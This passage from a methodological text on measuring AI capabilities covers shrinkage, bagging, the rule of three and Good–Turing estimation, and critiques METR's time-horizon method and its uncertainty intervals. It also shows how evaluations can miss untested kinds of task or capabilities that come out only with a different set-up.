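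The table uses the same weight for every domain. Many methods instead calculate a separate σ² for each score with the usual formula, which gives zero for security because its observed score is 0%. That score then gets all the weight and the estimate stays at 0%, although the score is no more certain than the others. Calculating σ² from the predicted rate avoids this. With a prediction of 10% and A at 0.01, the security estimate becomes 5%.

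Shrinkage usually makes a set of scores across many systems more accurate overall. For finding a system's unexpected strengths and weaknesses, the observed scores and their intervals are a better starting point. Reporting both the observed and shrunken scores, with the source of the prediction, lets readers see how far pooling has moved each score.

### When averaging over resamples does help

Leo Breiman introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", in 1996. The analyst repeats an entire procedure on many resamples and averages the results. As explained earlier, this does not improve the estimate of a mean, but it can reduce error when the procedure includes a choice that small changes in the data can reverse.

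Choosing the number of factors in a table of scores is such a choice. If the second factor only just passes the test, removing one AI model might lead the analyst to keep one factor instead of two, and every prediction from the analysis would jump. With bagging, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a resample of the models.
2. Choose the number of factors and fit them.
3. Use the fitted factors to predict the scores of interest, such as a model's results on tasks it has not attempted.
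4. Repeat many times and average the predictions.

If 60% of the resamples yield a two-factor model and 40% a one-factor model, the averaged prediction draws on both. A small change in the data then shifts these percentages slightly instead of switching the prediction from one model to the other.

Suppose the evidence is borderline, so that half of all studies would choose one factor and half would choose two. Coded as 0 or 1, the choice has a variance of 1/4 across studies. If the test statistic follows a bell curve and the bootstrap reproduces its spread, the share of resamples that give two factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Averaging over resamples therefore removes two-thirds of the variance that comes from the choice. When the evidence clearly favours one answer, averaging changes little, and it can slightly increase the error because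 a few resamples still give the wrong answer.

In step 1, subsets drawn without replacement are again safer than bootstrap resamples. Bagging also doesn't remove the error that comes from having few models or tasks. The averaged predictions come from a mixture of one-factor and two-factor analyses, so they may be steadier than either, but the analyst can't use them to determine how many abilities there are.

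## What resampling cannot reveal

Every resample consists of results the evaluator already has. If no task in the evaluation required a certain capability, no resample contains such a task, and the interval does not reflect the gap. Choosing a better resampling unit or drawing more resamples would not change this.

### Why a missing kind of task has no weight

A score on n tasks is a weighted average in which each result has a weight of 1/n. A resample that includes a task c times changes its weight to c/n, so a task it leaves out has a weight of zero. The weight of a whole kind of task, such as web tasks that involve dragging a pin across a map, is the sum of those tasks' weights. If the evaluator ran no map tasks, that kind has a weight of zero in every resample.

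Simple algebra shows how far off the score could be. Suppose map tasks make up a share q of the target population, and the system would solve a share m of them and a share r of everything else. Its true score is then

(1 − q)r + qm

The evaluation estimates only r, the score on the kinds of tasks it tested. The score on map tasks, m, could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true score could be anywhere from (1 − q)r to (1 − q)r + q, where q is map tasks' share of web work. If r is 50%, the range is 47.5% to 52.5% when map tasks are 5% of web work, and 35% to 65% when they are 30%. A thousand more tasks of the kinds already tested would make the estimate of r more precise but would not narrow this range.

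A rare kind of task hardly affects the average score, but some readers care more about that kind of task than about the average. If a company needs a system to plan delivery routes on a map, a web score without map tasks does not measure that ability, however narrow the score's confidence interval is.

Success rates can differ widely between kinds of task that sound closely related. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. An evaluation made up equally of monitoring and launching tasks would give an average success rate of about 57%. Its bootstrap interval would be centred near 57% however well the agents did on coding tasks, because the evaluation doesn't include any.

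A parametric bootstrap draws new data from a curve or model fitted to the results, so it can generate scores that no run achieved. But for an untested kind of task, those scores depend on what the analyst assumed when choosing that curve or model. Shrinkage would predict the missing score from other tasks, and that prediction also depends on the analyst's assumptions.

### Not tested, not solved or not brought out

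A profile can fail to show a capability for three different reasons.

| What happened | What the results contain | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No task required the capability | Nothing about it | Tasks that require it |
| The system can't do such tasks, or rarely can | Only failures | More tasks, to lower the upper limit on its success rate |
| The system could do them with a different set-up | Only failures | A different set-up |

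The cases in the last two rows can produce identical data. They differ in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, budget and training used to bring out what a system can do.

Suppose the invented system could solve 40% of security tasks with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, but none without one. If the evaluator didn't supply a debugger, that would explain the ten failures in ten tasks. Running 300 tasks without it would produce 300 failures and an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate. This limit would be correct for the system without a debugger but far too low if an attacker gave it one.

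The bootstrap also holds the set-up fixed, so it could not have predicted the drop that Bjarnason and colleagues saw when they changed one model's scaffold.

### The chance of missing a capability

If an evaluator draws tasks at random, the chance of missing a capability is easy to calculate. When a share q of real tasks requires it, each draw misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

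(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of tasks require a capability, a random sample of 20 tasks has a 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, probability of including none that require it. The evaluator needs 59 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Share of real tasks that require the capability | Chance that 20 tasks miss it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
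| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

One example shows that a kind of task exists, but it is far too little to measure how well a model does on it. An evaluator would have to draw about 310 tasks at random for a 95% chance of getting at least ten of a kind that makes up 5% of the population. Writing ten tasks of that kind on purpose and weighting them by their share of the population takes much less work.

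Covering every kind of task also takes a larger sample than covering one particular kind. If web work consists of twenty equally common kinds, a sample of 59 tasks has a 95% chance of including any particular kind, but on average it misses about one of the twenty. A 95% chance of covering all twenty takes about 117 tasks.

### The rule of three

The same formula also works in reverse. If something did not happen in n independent random tasks, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is the value of θ for which (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. For small θ, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

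If none of 100 random web tasks involved a map, map tasks probably make up no more than 3% of the population. If a system failed all 100, its success rate under that set-up is probably no more than 3%. This approximation, 3 divided by the number of tasks, is slightly too high in small samples. It gives 15% for 20 tasks, where the exact limit is 13.9%, and 30% for ten, where the exact limit is 25.9%. The Clopper–Pearson limit of 30.8% given earlier for ten failures is higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%.

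By the same rule, a system that passes all of 300 random tasks has a failure rate of at most about 1%, so a claim of 99% reliability needs at least about 300 tasks. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

### Why the arithmetic fails for hand-picked tasks

These calculations require tasks drawn at random from the target population, but evaluators seldom choose tasks that way. They usually write or choose tasks that a script can mark, that fit the budget, and that are neither far too easy nor far too hard. If map tasks need a human marker and the evaluator uses only scripts, the sample will contain no map tasks, whether it has 59 tasks or 59,000.

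Partial selection also makes a kind of task easier to miss. If the evaluator's method makes map tasks half as likely to appear as they are in real work, their share of the draws falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the evaluator needs 119 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. Usually nobody knows how much the method favours or disfavours a kind of task, so nobody can correct the figure.

A researcher at METR, whose measurements of AI agents are discussed below, explains in a note on the limits of its method that the organisation mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one to two years, and that selection bias is possible even though it tries to be equally fair to people and models. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical marking biases tests towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messiness of real work. That is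 a plausible direction for the bias, but estimating its size requires results on messy tasks.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Repeated answers can contain some information about what has not yet appeared. Suppose an evaluator asks a system 50 times to name a mathematical theorem, groups the answers by theorem, and finds that six theorems appear exactly once. Good–Turing estimation, published by I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of answers:

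6/50 = 12%

About 12% of further answers should therefore name a theorem that has not appeared before.

Each of the 50 answers would be new to someone who had seen the other 49 only if its theorem appeared just once in the sample. Six answers meet that condition, so the next answer should be new about 12% of the time. This share falls as more answers come in and fewer theorems remain unseen.

With so few answers, the estimate is rough. If four other theorems appeared exactly twice, its standard error is about 7 percentage points by the usual large-sample formula.

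Evaluators can apply the method to failures too. If they sort 50 failed web runs by cause and six causes appear only once, about 12% of further failures should have a cause not yet on the list. The estimate holds only for further runs of the same kind. A site that the evaluator never visits may cause failures that cannot appear in the data.

### How many theorems do language models know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, extended this idea to estimate how much language models know but have not yet said. They call the method KnowSum:

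1. Ask a model the same question many times.
2. Check each answer against an outside source and discard invalid ones.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use those counts to estimate how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers.

They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki. They then estimated what 100 times as many additional answers, about 60 million, would add. The table gives the results for six of the models, all now old, counting only items with "theorem" in their names.

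| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower because fewer of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that counting unseen knowledge can change how models rank. They also say that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know, although seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total of theorems.

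The method was tested by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest contained. The predictions closely matched the true numbers. These tests cover extrapolation to at most three times the data, whereas the published totals rely on extrapolation to 100 times.

The formula becomes unstable when extrapolating that far. The original version multiplies the number of items seen s times by t^s, with alternating signs, so at t = 100 the first three weights are 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that keeps only the first k counts and shrinks their weights. With k = 8, which suited most models, the first four weights are about 8, −26, 52 and −65. If one theorem appeared four times instead of three, the estimated total would fall by about 118.

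They report that the estimates level off at around t = 80, so they chose t = 100. But the smoothed formula levels off regardless of how much knowledge the model contains, because its weights approach fixed values as t grows. A plateau is therefore not evidence that further sampling would reveal little new knowledge.

Some of the published totals also contradict each other. Mistral-7B's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but 1,276 for all human diseases, which include them. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have lower totals for all mathematical concepts than for theorems alone. Qwen2.5-7B has an estimated 95 unseen diseases of body parts but no unseen diseases overall. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o, whose totals differ by 125.

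Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the prompt and sampling method that produced the answers. Clearer instructions, a higher temperature and sampling without a cut-off for unlikely words all increased the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. The total excludes any theorem that the model has learned but would never name in reply to this prompt. Naming a theorem is also much easier than using it in a proof. Li and colleagues note that counting proof techniques would be hard, because a machine can't easily identify which ones a proof uses.

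### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a useful test of these limits because its researchers use a careful bootstrap and have published a good deal about what it leaves out. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. Time skilled people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If there is no valid time, use an expert's estimate.
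2. Run the model on each task, typically eight times.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

log-odds of success = β(ln h − ln t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

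The test METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families. METR calculates its intervals with the hierarchical bootstrap described earlier, refitting the curve to each resample. The intervals were already wide in the previous, smaller version, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, which METR measured with the January version, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

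Lee explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. It had few failures on the longest tasks, so a resample that leaves out several of those failures gives a much longer time horizon.

No task in the test takes a person more than 30 hours, so the upper end of 66 hours is longer than any task Opus 4.6 attempted. The resamples produced that figure only because the assumed curve continues past the longest task, as in a parametric bootstrap.

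### What METR's bootstrap holds fixed

Every resample is fitted with the same type of curve, so resampling cannot show how much the result depends on that choice. In March 2026, a researcher at METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

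For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These changes mostly stayed within the published intervals, but only because the intervals were already wide for other reasons. The same note describes a mistake in the original fitting method, which METR had corrected earlier that month. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Bootstrapping could not reveal the mistake because every resample was fitted with the same method.

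Another problem with the curve is that it assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty in METR's data hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and then rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve shared by all 26 models, which better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Testing on left-out tasks can expose a badly chosen curve, whereas refitting the same curve to resampled data only shows how much that curve varies.

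METR's bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. Experts estimated 29% of them, and most of the longer tasks have no measured time. The March note finds that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. It suggests that correcting for this noise could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but doesn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's horizons with the uncertainty in human times included, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,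 because an error that affects all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. METR's trend over time is therefore more trustworthy than its figure for any one model.

### Tasks outside METR's test

In its March note, METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty and says that its intervals already account for it. That is true for tasks like those in the test. When METR used only the tasks it has not published, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is within the interval of 5 to 66 hours.

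Resampling software tasks cannot show how a model would perform on other kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so a different distribution gives a different horizon. METR reported in an earlier note on limits that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that ratio held for a model with a software horizon of five hours, its horizon for visual tasks would be between 3 and 7.5 minutes, far below any interval built from software tasks.

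METR (2026) reports that the January revision of its software test raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, so the new tasks may not account for all of these changes.

The note on limits also discusses 99% time horizons, which would show when people can rely on a system almost completely. Measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which matches the rule of three, but the entire test has only 228. The tasks must be diverse because 300 similar ones could all lack the feature that makes the system fail in use. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of marking errors, no system could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

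In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

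The earlier test consisted of tasks that a program could mark, so resampling it could not have revealed either weakness. Finding them required new tasks and human judgement.

### Predicting the scores of an unfamiliar model

Evaluators can save money by testing a model on a few tasks and predicting its results on the rest from earlier models' results. The resampling unit is then the model, and the zero-weight argument applies again. If no earlier model resembled the new one, no resample includes a model like it.

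Suppose that in thirty earlier models, web scores were about 20 points below coding scores, give or take 5 points. A new system scores 80% in coding, so the evaluator skips the web tasks and predicts 60%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Resampling the thirty models shows that the relationship is stable. But if the developer trained the new system heavily on web browsing, it might solve 90% of web tasks. The prediction would then be 30 points too low, and neither the interval nor the resampling would reveal the error.

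Choosing the most informative tasks has the same weakness. A task that no earlier model solved doesn't help predict their scores, so a method that selects informative tasks will drop it. That task could be the only one on which a much stronger model differs from its predecessors. A short test built this way can rank familiar models accurately and still miss a new capability.

A few direct tests provide a partial check. A system with a true web score of 60% would solve nine or more of ten random web tasks only 4.6% of the time, compared with 74% for a system with a true score of 90%. Ten tasks would therefore usually reveal a 30-point difference from the expected score, but not a 10-point one.

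High scores on existing benchmarks can also be poor guides to performance on new work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Looking for what is missing

An evaluator can start by listing the kinds of task in the target population and how many of each the evaluation included. The list for the invented system's ten web tasks might look like this, with each kind's share of the population taken from a record of what people ask such systems to do.

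| Kind of web task | Share of real work | Tasks run | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and comparing | 40% | 5 | 4 |
| Filling in forms | 35% | 5 | 1 |
| Maps and drag-and-drop | 15% | 0 | – |
| Logging in with an emailed code | 10% | 0 | – |

Weighted by their shares, the two tested kinds contribute 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20, or 39 percentage points. The untested kinds could add 0 to 25 points, so the web score could be between 39% and 64% even before allowing for sampling error. The list also shows where the next ten tasks would be most useful. It can include only kinds that someone has thought of, so it helps to draw some tasks at random from real records and to ask people who do the work what is missing.

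When a system solves nearly everything, the evaluator needs harder tasks, because otherwise the upper end of the estimate depends on an assumed curve. Newly written tasks also guard against the possibility that the system saw the old ones in training. When a system solves nothing, easier versions of the same tasks can show which step it fails at.

Evaluators should also vary the elicitation when a system has no successes in a domain. Before concluding that the invented system is weak at security, they should check the records for errors like the misread confidence values in Cacioli's first version, then rerun the ten tasks with other prompts, more computing time, a different scaffold and the tools a skilled person would use. These reruns matter because even a hundred failures only lower the upper limit on the success rate for the set-ups tried, and one genuine success would show that the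 capability exists in some form.

Trying many set-ups will sometimes produce a success by luck. If the system has a 1% chance of solving a task by guesswork, 100 attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time. The evaluator should therefore test the successful set-up on new tasks before reporting a success rate for it.

The report's wording should make clear which of these situations applies.

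| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The evaluator ran no map tasks | "Not tested" |
| The system failed ten security tasks without a debugger | "No success observed in ten tasks without a debugger; 95% upper limit 31%" |
| The system later solved four of ten new tasks with a debugger | "Solved four of ten tasks with a debugger" |

A missing score should never be counted as zero in a chart or an average. Similarly, a model's absence from METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is no sign that it did badly. METR may leave out a release because it has limited capacity.

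"Not able" is a much stronger claim than "not observed", and it needs a reason that doesn't depend on the sample. For example, a system that accepts only text can't read a photograph, which is clear without running a task. Even then, the claim applies only to the system as tested, because a new scaffold could add a tool that turns photographs into text.
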